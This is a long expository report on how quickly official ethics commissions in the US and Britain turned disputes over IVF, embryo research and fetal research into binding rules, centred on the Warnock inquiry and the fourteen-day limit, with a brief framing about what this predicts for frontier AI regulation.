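# How quickly official ethics commissions have settled contested technologies, and what that predicts for AI

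## What ethics commissions do and what counts as settling a question

An ethics commission is a group that a government or legislature appoints to advise it on a moral question of public policy. Some commissions are temporary and dissolve once they have reported, while others are permanent and already have members, staff and a budget when a question arises. Governments have used them most often for medicine and biology, where a new technique can reach the clinic before any law covers it and citizens disagree about whether to permit it.

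In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising a human egg with sperm outside the body and then placing the embryo in a womb. Embryo research means studying human embryos in the laboratory during their first days of growth, which normally destroys them. Cloning means making an embryo that is a genetic copy of an existing person or animal, usually by moving the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. Later commissions have also dealt with gene editing, which alters DNA at a chosen place.

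Governments are in a similar position with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The technology is changing quickly, the laws on it are new, and people disagree deeply about what to allow. The biomedical record gives some idea of how long it takes to turn such a disagreement into an enforceable rule, and how often the attempt fails. Interpreting that record requires knowing what commissions are for and what counts as settling a dispute.

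### Who sits on a commission, and what its advice is worth

The United States set an early pattern. In 1972 the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had for decades left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. Two years later Congress created a commission, known as the National Commission, to advise on protecting the subjects of medical and behavioural research. The secretary of health, education and welfare appointed its eleven members, all from outside the federal government. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body on health, lists them in *The Spectrum of Societal Responses* (1995) as three physicians, two psychologists, three lawyers, two professors of ethics and a civic leader.

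Gray (1995), who served on the staff, describes the routine in *Bioethics Commissions*. The members kept their ordinary jobs and met once a month, on a Friday and Saturday, with a dinner or other social event on Friday night. They held hearings, commissioned papers from scholars and sponsored studies. After each meeting, the staff went through the transcript, turned what the members had said into draft text and sent it to them ten days before the next meeting.

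Members are chosen only partly for their expertise. Congress set up a successor, known as the President's Commission (1980–83), to cover medical care as well as research. President Carter gave the chair to Morris Abram, a lawyer who had helped in Carter's election. Abram knew little about most of the topics and relied on an expert staff director. Gray thinks some appointments like this are probably inevitable, since officials may want to reward people or may simply like their views.

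Commissions also differ in how openly they work. Both of these American bodies deliberated in public, while the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law met in private. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Criteria for Success* (1995), openness lets opponents object while the members are still making up their minds, so the report surprises nobody. The argument for privacy is that a member who speaks for a church or trade union can compromise more easily when the rest of the group is not listening.

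An ethics commission's recommendations bind nobody until a legislature, minister or agency turns them into a binding rule, meaning a statute, regulation or funding condition that the state can enforce. Abram and the lawyer Susan Wolf wrote that such a body "has only the power of persuasion". In *The Value of Consensus*, Benjamin (1995) treats this remark as the practical argument for near-unanimity.

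Congress required the secretary either to accept the National Commission's recommendations or to publish reasons for rejecting them. The department sometimes responded quickly. The commission made its recommendations on fetal research in May 1975, and the department soon proposed regulations, though it needed some anyway. After the commission's 1978 report on research with people in mental institutions, the department proposed regulations but never adopted them. In 1979 the department's own Ethics Advisory Board reported on IVF, and the report went to a new secretary who had little interest in the subject. By 1995, according to the Institute of Medicine, no secretary had formally accepted or rejected it.

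### Four stages to time

The path from a new technique to a working rule divides into four stretches of time.

| Stage | Begins with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up time | The trigger: the event that makes a government act, such as a first birth, a scandal or a published experiment | The commission's first meeting or, for a body that already exists, the request for advice |
| Deliberation time | The first meeting or the request | The published report |
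| Adoption time | The published report | A binding rule on the question the report answered |
| Duration of the rule | The rule's entry into force | The rule's repeal or replacement |

Identifying the trigger takes judgement. Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a national commission in 1968, soon after the first human heart transplants, but no commission resulted. The Tuskegee scandal, four years later, prompted Congress to act. The United States took six years to legislate for a commission if we count from Mondale's hearings, but two if we count from the scandal. The definition in the table favours the later date because the scandal is what made Congress act, though a critic might think this makes governments look unfairly fast.

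A commission can also be slow to start after the decision to create one. Members of the President's Commission were sworn in fourteen months after the statute that created it. The White House and Congress were at odds, the White House was slow to choose members, and nobody had budgeted for the commission. The department eventually found the money by shutting down the Ethics Advisory Board.

Some reports never lead to a rule, or have not yet done so. Leaving them out of an average would make adoption look quicker than it is, so it is better to count the time from each report to the present as a minimum. Statisticians call such unfinished cases "censored". Rules still in force can be treated the same way, since nobody knows how long they will last.

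### Agreement inside the commission

A commission reaches a usable consensus when most of its members sign a recommendation that a government can turn into a rule, even if they have different reasons for signing.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the National Commission, found that its members usually agreed even on detailed recommendations but not on the principles behind them. The Catholics offered Catholic principles and the humanists offered humanist ones, so, Toulmin wrote, "they could not agree why they agreed about it". Benjamin classes this as overlapping consensus, the political philosopher John Rawls's term for a conclusion that people reach from different starting points.

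Parties to a compromise agree on even less, because they do not share the conclusion. Benjamin's example is the British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, where most members recommended allowing embryo research until fourteen days after fertilisation and banning it after that. A member who thought an embryo had the same moral standing as an adult and one who thought its standing far lower could both sign without changing their minds, provided each preferred a single recommendation to deadlock.

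Benjamin attributes a majority's view to the whole group only if every member agreed to settle the matter by voting. Otherwise, he attributes it only to the people who voted for it. The definition of usable consensus is looser, since a minister can act on a majority report with dissents attached.

The second half of the definition, that somebody can turn the recommendation into a rule, matters as much as the first. In its 1983 report on access to health care, the President's Commission split over whether to speak of a right to care. The staff wanted the word and most commissioners did not, so the report spoke of a societal obligation instead. A compromise like that can win many signatures and still give a legislature little to enact. The report's critics included Ronald Bayer, who thought the poor had lost their best political language, and Baruch Brody, who thought the members had hidden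 a real disagreement about justice and should have set out the rival theories and asked the public to choose.

By contrast, a hospital ethics committee in Benjamin's paper spent two years on whether a pregnant Jehovah's Witness may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, then only described the competing principles and left the decision to the patient and doctor. This was candid, but it did not give a rule to people who had been waiting for one.

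### How disputes end

A question counts as settled when a binding rule is in force and the main parties work within it, even if nobody has changed their mind. The literature on scientific controversy suggests that a stricter standard would leave almost no cases to count.

Engelhardt and Caplan (1987), in *Scientific Controversies*, collected essays on how such disputes end, with case studies of the supposed cancer drug Laetrile, the classification of homosexuality as a disease, workplace safety standards and nuclear power. They distinguished five kinds of ending, or "closure", which Beder (1991), in *Controversy and Closure*, sets out:

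- Sound argument: the parties freely come to the same view of the facts.
- Consensus: one position prevails and people accept it, whatever its merits.
- Negotiation: the parties follow a procedure they have agreed on and live with a result that many of them do not think best.
- Force: an outside authority declares the answer, or one side loses its funding.
- Loss of interest: people stop caring, and nobody has resolved anything.

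Only sound argument involves agreement on the merits. In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), a chapter in the same book, Tom Beauchamp treats closure as the end of a controversy, which may fall short of final resolution or of truth.

Sound argument is unlikely to end the disputes that reach ethics commissions. Engelhardt and Caplan observe in their introduction, *Patterns of controversy and closure* (1987), that people usually expect facts and rigorous reasoning to resolve a scientific dispute. Disputes in ethics and politics seem to go somewhat differently. Brian Martin, who studies scientific controversies, writes that analysts commonly split mixed cases into two disputes, one about knowledge and one about everything else. On that view, trials could establish whether fluoride in tap water protects children's teeth, and people could go on arguing indefinitely about whether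 a government may medicate everybody through the water supply. Martin has reservations about this approach because it takes the scientific orthodoxy of the day for granted. Embryo research divides in much the same way. Biologists can say when the first nervous tissue forms, but a parliament must still decide whether a researcher may use an embryo the day before.

A question that goes to a commission tends to be closed by a mixture of negotiation and force. The members negotiate a text, and a legislature votes on it. Opponents who accept the legislature's authority have lost under an agreed procedure, while those who think no majority may decide such a question have been overruled. The test of "working within the rule" is whether, in practice, the losing side applies for licences and campaigns for amendments or defies the law. A question does not pass this test when people merely lose interest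 in it, because there is then no rule to work within.

A closed question can also reopen, which is the reason for timing how long a rule lasts. Beder's example is the sewage on Sydney's beaches. The Water Board's engineers agreed on outfalls that would discharge it in deeper water, then won over the politicians. At the start of the summer of 1988–89 the public seemed content too. But the agreement between experts and decision-makers had not settled the question for the wider community, and on Good Friday 1989 almost a quarter of a million people went to Bondi Beach to protest.

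Beder also notes that one kind of closure can pass for another. A government may impose a decision and present it as the product of sound argument. An expert report, such as one from a commission, makes this easier.

### What governments want from commissions

There are many reasons to appoint a commission besides getting advice. The Institute of Medicine lists nineteen functions for bodies that deliberate on medical ethics. Most are respectable, such as educating the public, documenting where people agree and drafting legislation, but the list also includes serving as a lightning rod for public concern, sanctioning delay and justifying spending. Gray adds that politicians may appoint a commission as a substitute for action when they have to do something and cannot agree on what.

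Brian and Cook-Deegan (2017), in *What's the Use?*, consider it legitimate for a commission to buy time while tempers cool. They also describe how a politician can benefit politically from rejecting a commission's advice. In 1994 a National Institutes of Health panel recommended allowing scientists, under certain conditions, to create embryos for research. President Clinton rejected that recommendation within hours of the report, which placed him to the panel's right, but adopted many of the less controversial ones.

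If a minister appoints a commission to put a question off, a long deliberation is what the minister wanted. The dates alone don't show whether a commission was slow because its question was hard or because nobody in power was in a hurry, so an average over past commissions will mix the two.

Success is just as hard to judge. By Brian and Cook-Deegan's account, every US state eventually adopted a statute modeled on *Defining Death*, the President's Commission's 1981 report on when doctors may declare a patient dead. Philosophers have attacked the report's reasoning since it was published. An earlier commission on the cost of medical care, which published its final report in 1932, produced no legislation, yet Gray found that health-policy specialists were still discussing it sixty years later.

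Evaluators can disagree about a single report. The Institute of Medicine regards *Splicing Life*, the President's Commission's 1982 study of human genetic engineering, as good public education that was not meant to change regulation. Brian and Cook-Deegan credit it with shaping federal oversight of gene therapy and rate it highly for practical effect.

Measuring a commission by whether its recommendations are adopted therefore assumes that its job is to resolve disputes. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Moral Discourse* (1995) allows that a commission may aim to clarify a dispute instead. The President's Council on Bioethics, under George W. Bush, laid out competing arguments and distrusted consensus for its own sake. Judged by binding rules, it will often appear to have failed at something it was not trying to do. Brian and Cook-Deegan warn against so narrow a measure, and they are right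 if the aim is to assess what commissions are worth. But this report is about how fast governments get from a contested technology to a rule, so the relevant evidence is the date of the rule, which is also easy for others to check.

### Which cases count

The record includes a case if an official body published a dated report on one identifiable question about a contested biomedical technology. This excludes influential unofficial groups, such as the Harvard Medical School committee that proposed criteria for brain death in 1968, because no government had asked for their advice or was obliged to respond. It also excludes reports on access to health care, which is not a technology. Each case covers a single question because commissions often answer dozens at once, and a law on one doesn't settle the others. If a body published several reports, each counts separately.

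Because the rule requires a dated report, any average deliberation time leaves out commissions that never published one. In 1985, for example, Congress authorised a Biomedical Ethics Board of twelve legislators, who were to choose an expert committee to study genetic engineering, fetal research and the feeding of dying patients. Congress took nearly a year to fill the board. The board, divided over abortion, took another thirty months to agree on fourteen experts, one of whom died before they could meet. The committee held its second and last meeting in February 1989 and never reported, so the average excludes it.

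## The British embryo inquiry, from the first IVF birth to a working regulator

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. Thirteen years later Britain had a statute on embryo research and a regulator issuing licences under it. In most countries policy on reproductive medicine has been late and unstable, and *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) treats Britain as the exception. Franklin worked from the inquiry's files, which were found in a government repository in Lancashire in 2016. They show how the members reached agreement and how long they took.

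### From the birth to the first meeting

Newspapers around the world celebrated the birth, though many people worried about secret experiments on embryos. No country had legislated on the subject, and the British government took no action for more than three years.

In February 1982 Robert Edwards, the physiologist whose work with the surgeon Patrick Steptoe had led to the first IVF birth, admitted on television that he had experimented on human embryos. Ministers decided in April to hold an inquiry. In a House of Lords debate on 9 July, Lord Campbell warned that IVF could "imperil the dignity of the human race". The government announced the inquiry the same month, chaired by Mary Warnock, and the committee first met in October.

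The inquiry's start-up time was eight months if the trigger was the broadcast, as it was by the test that identified the Tuskegee scandal as a trigger. Most accounts begin with the birth, which makes the start-up time a little over four years. The longer figure is still a fair measure of how long Britain went without official advice on a technique that already worked.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
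| Start-up, counted from the broadcast | February 1982 to October 1982 | 8 months |
| Start-up, counted from the birth | July 1978 to October 1982 | 4 years 3 months |
| Deliberation | October 1982 to July 1984 | 21 months |
| Adoption | July 1984 to November 1990 | About 6¼ years |
| From the Act to a working regulator | November 1990 to 1991 | Under a year |
| Duration of the rule | 1991 to December 2026 | 35 years, still running |

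The committee's work took about a fifth of the period between the broadcast and the Act, and nearly three-quarters of the period came after the committee had reported.

### Changing the question

The committee had sixteen members and a wide brief, from sperm donation and surrogacy to embryo research. *The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, a chapter-by-chapter summary, notes that the brief did not include abortion or contraception. The exclusion mattered because campaigners against the Abortion Act of 1967 saw the regulation of IVF as a chance to overturn the Act. Franklin suggests that staying out of the abortion debate was perhaps the committee's main difficulty.

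*Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) reports that nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field sent evidence to the committee, and members of the public sent another 695 letters and submissions. The committee never explained how much weight it gave to these contributions. The contributors disagreed about the status of the embryo, and few used philosophical language.

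On 9 November 1983, fifteen members of the inquiry spent a full-day meeting on embryo research. The first substantial item was a tally of letters. Eight correspondents supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 opposed experiments on embryos. People who were content with IVF had little reason to write, so the count probably exaggerated the opposition. Even so, it showed the majority, who were inclined to permit research, that they would need a rule the public could accept.

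The secretariat's main briefing paper noted that members had already set aside the question of when life begins, agreeing that it was "a matter of belief as much as science". They would ask instead what moral status an embryo should have, and therefore how far the law should protect it. The paper divided this into eleven practical questions, such as whether anyone should be allowed to create embryos for research, whose consent a researcher would need and who would decide which experiments to allow. It also listed possible time limits for research, which were five or six days, when the embryo begins to implant in the womb; eleven or twelve days, when implantation ends; and fourteen days.

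Somebody who believes that a person exists from fertilisation will want full protection for the embryo, whether the question is when life begins or how much protection the embryo deserves. Changing the question to one about protection helped everyone else, because a committee can compromise more easily on degrees of protection, where there are many positions between a ban and no rule at all, than on when life begins.

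### Why fourteen days

The same briefing paper warned members against tying the limit to how long scientists could keep an embryo alive, because a technical breakthrough could overturn such a limit. The members needed one based on a change in the embryo itself.

Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist who had joined after the geneticist Walter Bodmer turned down the invitation, was the committee's most senior scientist. She provided an argument that starts from what becomes of the embryo's cells. A fertilised egg divides into a ball of cells, each of which could at first grow into a complete embryo. By the time the ball has become hollow, at the blastocyst stage, most of its cells can only form the placenta and membranes. The future fetus comes from a small group of cells inside, which flattens into a disc as the embryo implants. At about fourteen days, a line of cells called the primitive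 streak begins to form at one end of the disc.

Until the primitive streak forms, nobody can tell how many individuals will develop. One streak normally leads to one fetus, two streaks lead to identical twins, and sometimes no streak forms. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, recalled in 2008 that this point persuaded most of the members. It gave them a reason to treat the embryo differently before and after the streak forms, without deciding when life begins.

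An opponent can reply that something worth protecting may exist even while the embryo can still split into twins. Critics also called the distinction between the early embryo and the "embryo proper" spurious, because development is continuous and the biologists had chosen which change to emphasise.

McLaren's discussion paper, "Where to Draw the Line?", is missing from the files. Franklin reconstructs its contents from an annex to one of the briefing papers, McLaren's 1984 article of the same title, and interviews. The annex isn't in McLaren's handwriting, so its link to McLaren is an inference, though a reasonable one because the published article closely matches it.

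The committee did not agree on a limit in days at its November meeting. Croft had expected sharp disagreement and was surprised to find it "the most constructive meeting we have had". A Home Office inspector had suggested a limit of twenty days, but Croft told the department that the committee would probably choose a much earlier one. Members had reached a view on research with every type of embryo except those created specifically for research.

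The committee agreed on fourteen days at its next meeting, on 8 December. Some members said that scientists widely considered this a reasonable limit. The minutes also mention the end of implantation and the primitive streak, so the committee had several reasons for the number and did not have to rank them. The published report emphasized another reason, that the beginnings of a nervous system become visible after fourteen days.

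Warnock explained in 2008 why the committee wanted a number as well as a biological stage. She said another scientist could always propose a more important stage, or somebody could claim that a particular embryo was developing late, but with a number "you could count the days on the calendar". Parliament eventually used both. The law sets the limit at fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body.

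Croft thought the reasoning "a bit tortuous" because there isn't really a point at which an embryo becomes special. That seems right if the fourteen-day limit is supposed to identify when an embryo begins to matter. The limit is easier to defend as a rule for laboratories, because researchers know in advance what they may do and an inspector can check whether they have complied. Franklin argues that a somewhat arbitrary line is even an advantage, since a later Parliament can move it without refuting a principle.

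Warnock, the chair, also compromised. She told the secretariat in October 1983 that she had no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, but she accepted that the strength of public feeling required controls. Hammond-Browning describes the committee's approach as utilitarian, meaning that it judged research by its benefits. The members denied in the report's foreword that adding up benefits could settle whether a technique was right, but their chapter on research is closer to Hammond-Browning's description because it allows the benefits of research to outweigh the respect due to an early embryo.

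### Seven dissenters with two different objections

Seven of the committee's sixteen members dissented on embryo research, but only three of them opposed all such research. The other four accepted research on embryos left over from infertility treatment but objected to creating embryos for research.

Thirteen members supported some embryo research, and nine supported research on embryos created for that purpose. Both majorities count as a usable consensus, though the second was much narrower. Citing seven dissenters without separating the two questions makes the fourteen-day limit look more fragile than it was. The narrower majority was enough for Parliament, which went on to allow both kinds of research under licence.

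### Six years between the report and the Act

The government published the report in July 1984. Its 64 recommendations passed into law at different speeds, but Franklin writes that they all passed more or less unchanged.

The committee had recommended criminal penalties for professionals who arranged surrogate pregnancies. Parliament banned commercial agencies and their advertising in the Surrogacy Arrangements Act of 1985, within about a year of the report. Legislation on embryo research took more than six years. MPs agreed early on commercial surrogacy, according to a February 1988 speech in the Commons (Hansard, 1988), but they were bitterly divided about embryo research. The same committee made both recommendations to the same government, so the difficulty of turning a report into law can't explain the gap.

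Opponents of research acted first. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who by then sat as an Ulster Unionist, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have banned research on IVF embryos. In February 1985 the Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66. It was a private member's bill, a type introduced by individual MPs and given little parliamentary time, and it never completed its passage through Parliament. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the scientists' lobbying group, credits that group with stopping it. Others later introduced their own bills.

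If the government had legislated then, it would probably have had to accept a ban on embryo research. Delay suited the scientists because the research remained lawful until Parliament acted. From 1985 a voluntary body licensed the work, which made the absence of a statute easier to defend.

The scientists used the time to change how MPs saw the subject, showing them how IVF worked and promoting the word "pre-embryo" for the first fourteen days, before the primitive streak appears. An MP who believed in protecting the unborn could then vote for research on the grounds that protection applied from a later stage. Opponents considered the word a trick. Bigg's *Anne McLaren and the Human Embryo Research Debates in Britain, 1982–1990* connects the campaign to preimplantation diagnosis, developed in the same years, in which doctors test an IVF embryo for inherited disease before placing it in the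 womb. This gave the researchers a practical benefit to point to. Warnock and McLaren both lobbied almost constantly until the Act passed.

After consulting the public, ministers left the choice to MPs. Their white paper, a statement of planned legislation, offered two versions of the law, one allowing research under strict limits and the other in effect banning it. The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now In Embryo* called this "a neat sidestep" and noted that, going by earlier votes, four in five MPs favoured full rights for the embryo. The magazine expected a final bill the following autumn, but the Commons did not debate one until April 1990.

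The Commons held the decisive debate on 23 April 1990. According to Hansard, one speaker reminded the House that research was already lawful, so the bill would either prohibit it or permit it under licence. The government gave its MPs a free vote, and the House chose to permit research by 362 votes to 189.

| | For research | Against research | Total voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1985, Powell's bill | 66 | 238 | 304 |
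| April 1990, government bill | 362 | 189 | 551 |

Between the two votes, the number of MPs voting for research rose by almost 300, while the number voting against it fell by only 49, which doesn't suggest a mass conversion. Fewer than half of the 650 MPs had voted in 1985, and the claim about four in five MPs matches the 78 per cent of those voting who supported Powell's bill. A general election also came between the two votes, so the totals don't show how many individuals changed their minds. Many MPs who had stayed away in 1985 or entered Parliament later evidently took the scientists' side once the government had offered a regulated alternative.

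Hammond-Browning, following the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the reversal to the scientists staying united while the religious opposition became increasingly divided. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the success of the "pre-embryo" argument, which gave religious MPs something to disagree about.

Baroness Hooper told the House of Lords in 2007 that the whole process had taken almost ten years and that this was "right and proper", arguing that the law's survival proved the value of the preparation. The six years helped to produce a law that the scientists could accept and most MPs would vote for. It's less clear that taking longer to adopt a rule makes it last. The ban on commercial surrogacy agencies took a year and was still in force when Hooper spoke. Much of the delay over embryos was spent waiting for a majority rather than preparing a better law.

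The Act became law in November 1990. It created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which began work the following year with the power to license and inspect clinics and laboratories. Breaking the most serious rules was a crime. Franklin describes the arrangement as a bargain in which the public tolerated controversial research and the researchers accepted very close supervision.

### How the settlement has held

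Parliament updated the Act in 2008 (Goodwin and Bates, 2016, *The powerless parliament*) and kept the fourteen-day limit. One dispute that year was over "saviour siblings", children whose parents choose them as embryos so that they can donate tissue to a sick brother or sister. On 19 May 2008, MPs voted on whether to ban the practice, again according to conscience (*Embryo experiments 2008 votes*, a record by the Christian Institute, a campaign group).

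In practice, the question is settled. Opponents of embryo research still hold their view, but they put forward amendments and publish voting records, and researchers apply for licences. The regulator has since approved stem cell lines from spare embryos, embryos made by transferring a cell nucleus, and embryos that combine human DNA with animal eggs. The political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, whom Franklin quotes, found that none of these caused the deadlock that comparable questions did in Germany and the United States. Parliament has also used regulations under the Act for newer techniques.

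However, for most of those years the fourteen-day limit didn't restrict anyone. In 1990 no one could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for fourteen days. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, wonders in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, or only a signal to the public that some things were off limits. Three decades of compliance with a rule that required so little of scientists is weaker evidence of a durable agreement than it appears. The licensing system is better evidence, because researchers have had to work under it from the start.

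The fourteen-day limit began to matter in 2016, when two research teams reported growing human embryos for close to two weeks. Scientists soon asked for a longer limit. A Nuffield Council workshop found that research beyond fourteen days could eventually bring significant benefits, but found no particular reason to expect rapid progress. Jonathan Montgomery, a former chair of the council, concluded that Parliament was unlikely to change the law without a much clearer scientific case, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*.

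By 2023 the Authority itself was asking the government to modernise the Act, and it has also recommended a longer limit for embryo research. The Health Council, which advises the Dutch government, proposed extending the limit in the Netherlands from fourteen to 28 days, according to the law firm Bristows' *Human embryo research*. Supporters of an extension call the period between day fourteen and day 28 a "black box" because little is known about development in those weeks, when many miscarriages and congenital disorders may begin.

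The Act has a second problem that a longer limit would not solve. Scientists can now grow structures resembling early embryos from stem cells, without fertilising an egg. No specific British law governs these embryo models. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (2024) recommended changing the Act to distinguish them from embryos and to ban placing them in a human or animal womb. The council opposed treating them as embryos, and later pointed to Australia, where a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted the research. For now, British researchers have a voluntary code.

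The committee wrote in 1984 that future techniques would raise issues it had not considered. The fourteen-day limit and the argument for it both depend on an embryo that began with fertilisation and develops on a known timetable. An embryo model may skip some of the stages, so a regulator can learn very little about it by counting days from fertilisation. *The Guardian* called in 2023 for a new panel like Warnock's to deal with embryo models, and Hammond-Browning had already asked for one in 2015 to look at new reproductive techniques in general.

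The most thorough review of the 14-day limit so far began in March 2025, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule*. It included a citizens' summit of 110 people. In June 2026 the council still described its aim as "not to advocate for a particular outcome", but on 8 December 2026 it recommended a new legal maximum of 30 days. A researcher who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for the project, which the Authority would enforce as a licence condition. The review took 21 months, as long as Warnock's committee spent on the whole field.

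The council chose 30 days partly so that researchers could study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. In 1984 the committee had defended its limit on the grounds that the nervous system had not yet begun to form. That defence does not work for 30 days, so the new proposal relies instead on the expected benefits, such as fewer miscarriages and better IVF, and on the safeguards that people in the public dialogue asked for. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, welcomed the proposal and thought Britain fortunate to have a regulator that could oversee the work. Smajdor objected that the public had learned of the benefits from the scientists who stood to gain, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now looked exaggerated.

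Both may be right. An experienced regulator makes a longer limit safer to grant than it would have been in 1990, but the medical benefits are still only predicted. The council is independent of government, so ministers have no duty to answer it. Only Parliament can change the limit, which was still fourteen days in December 2026.

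## How long commissions take to report, and what sets the pace

Warnock's committee deliberated for 21 months. American ethics commissions have answered a president's question in six days, and one of them took about a year and a half to publish its first report. They are useful to compare because they all worked for the same federal government, sometimes with the same people, but had very different deadlines, memberships and questions.

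### Waiting for members

In the United States, appointing a commission's members has often taken longer than writing its report. President Nixon signed the act creating the National Commission on 12 July 1974, and its eleven members took the oath on 3 December, nearly five months later. Start-up took about two years and four months if counted from July 1972, when the press exposed the Tuskegee study.

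Clinton created the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) on 3 October 1995 by executive order, which did not depend on Congress. Federal officials had proposed a new national body in 1993. The commission first met a year after the order, on 4 October 1996. It could not start earlier because the White House had delayed the appointments, according to BioCentury's *The national bioethics committee; Light's out for reform* (1996).

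Clinton's order creating the commission appears in the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *1996-1997 Annual Report* (1998). It set the commission to expire after two years unless the president extended it, so half of that time had passed before the members met. The order also gave every agency that ran or funded research on people 120 days to report to the commission on how it protected them, but the commission still had no members when that deadline passed.

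A deadline doesn't help before a commission has members. In 1985 Congress authorised an expert committee, from which it wanted a report on fetal research, but the due date passed before anyone had joined.

A commission that already has members can take up a new question almost immediately. On 23 February 1997 the British newspaper The Observer broke the news of Dolly, a sheep that scientists in Scotland had cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton wrote to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) the next day. This speed was partly luck, because NBAC had first met less than five months before. If the news had come a year earlier, the commission would have existed by executive order but had no members.

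### Fetal research in five and a half months

The National Commission's first subject was research on living human fetuses. The Supreme Court had recognised a right to abortion in 1973, and many legislators feared that researchers were doing things to fetuses before or after an abortion that nobody would do to a patient. That year the House voted 354 to 9 to stop the health department from funding research on a fetus outside the womb whose heart was still beating. The final act, a compromise, suspended federally funded research on living fetuses before or after an induced abortion, except to save the fetus, until the commission made its recommendations. Congress gave the commission four months.

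The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects had four months to report, counted from the start of the month after its members were sworn in, so its deadline was 30 April 1975 (*Research on the Fetus*, 1975). The secretary received the recommendations on 21 May (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 1975), three weeks late and five and a half months after the swearing-in. The full report, with the reasoning, followed on 25 July, nearly eight months after the swearing-in. The shorter figure is the better measure of deliberation time because the secretary could act on the recommendations as soon as they arrived.

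The members met seven times on the subject, and others did most of the groundwork during that period. A team at Yale reviewed more than 3,000 scientific publications to find out what fetal research consisted of. Researchers at Battelle, a contract research organisation, studied whether certain medical advances had needed experiments on living fetuses, and a group at Columbia worked out how to tell whether a delivered fetus could survive. Eight ethicists and philosophers, religious and secular, wrote papers on their positions, and Toulmin compared the papers to find where they agreed. In February the commission spent a day hearing 23 witnesses, and in March it questioned the ethicists in person.

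Gray gives much of the credit to the members. The same eleven people served throughout, except for two who died and were not replaced. They elected their own chair, the obstetrician Kenneth Ryan, at their first meeting. In the first few months they also pushed out their executive director, a career official of the National Institutes of Health, because they saw a conflict of interest in having an NIH official help judge research that the institutes paid for. By Gray's account, members who disagreed deeply about abortion learned to take each other seriously under the pressure of the first report, and continued to do so.

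Opinions of the deadline were divided. Gray surveyed former members and staff in 1993 and received twelve replies about this commission. Five people thought the deadline had harmed the fetal research report, and two thought it had been a major help. All twelve rated the report at least partly successful, but they were judging their own work.

### Agreeing on rules before reasons

The commissioners finished quickly partly because, as Toulmin observed, they could agree on recommendations without agreeing on principles. They did not try to decide whether a fetus is a person, and said so in their report. They wrote that a fetus deserves respect whatever its chances of survival, then turned to what researchers should be allowed to do.

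They then separated research meant to benefit the fetus or the woman from research meant only to produce knowledge, and fetuses that a woman intended to carry to term from those she intended to abort. They also distinguished research before, during and after an abortion. Toulmin thought that agreement came from taking one hard class of cases at a time and comparing it with easier ones, and the votes fit this explanation. The commission adopted eleven of its sixteen recommendations unanimously, two of them with an abstention, and its members did not disagree about research intended to help the fetus or the woman.

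The members disagreed mainly about a few issues, including research on a fetus awaiting abortion. They all accepted that such a fetus deserved the same protection as any other, and that researchers could expose it to no more than minimal risk, but they disagreed about what this meant in practice. A drug that crosses the placenta might injure a child born months later but have no effect on a fetus aborted within two weeks. Some members concluded that the risk to a fetus about to be aborted was therefore minimal. Others wanted to forbid any procedure that researchers would not use on a fetus going to term, partly because the woman might change her mind.

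The commission did not resolve this. It allowed research within the ordinary limits and proposed, by eight votes to one, that a national ethics body review the difficult cases. David Louisell, a law professor who opposed abortion, dissented. He answered the argument that the fetus would die anyway by saying that everyone will die. He also called the review body an "escape hatch" and argued that nobody had found a principle to justify the exceptions.

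Louisell had identified a real problem, because the members had met their deadline partly by passing the hardest cases to a board that did not yet exist. The department agreed that the board was necessary, but the secretary did not appoint one until 1978, so for about three years researchers with a difficult case had no board to review it.

Congress had also asked the members to identify the ethical principles behind all research on people. They wrote that the deadline had forced them to make rules for fetuses before they could study those principles. In 1978 they published three principles, respect for persons, beneficence and justice, in the *Belmont Report*. If they had insisted on settling the principles first, fetal research would probably have stayed suspended for years.

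### A slower start on an easier question

The President's Commission published its first report, *Defining Death*, in 1981. That was two years after the members were appointed, according to Gray, and about eighteen months after their January 1980 swearing-in. Even eighteen months was more than three times as long as the National Commission spent on fetal research.

Defining death was not a harder question than fetal research. Alexander Capron, the law professor who directed the commission's staff, places the definition of death among the topics on which years of debate had already produced general agreement (*Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, 2017). Few people would say there was such agreement on fetal research in 1975.

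Turnover can't explain why the commission's first report took so long. Twenty-one people held its eleven seats over the years, and only three served throughout. The terms were staggered, and two early members had to leave because the statute barred federal employees. But the largest change came in 1982, after the first report was out, when Ronald Reagan's appointees took eight of the seats.

Turnover among members affected the later reports. Gray found that new members reopened work in progress, above all on access to health care, and recommends giving a commission a fixed life with fixed members. Capron accepts that turnover disrupts the work but thinks it is worthwhile because newcomers test whether a draft can persuade people who did not help write it. Gray's advice seems better for speed. Capron's argument concerns the quality of the result and keeping a commission connected to the sitting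 president.

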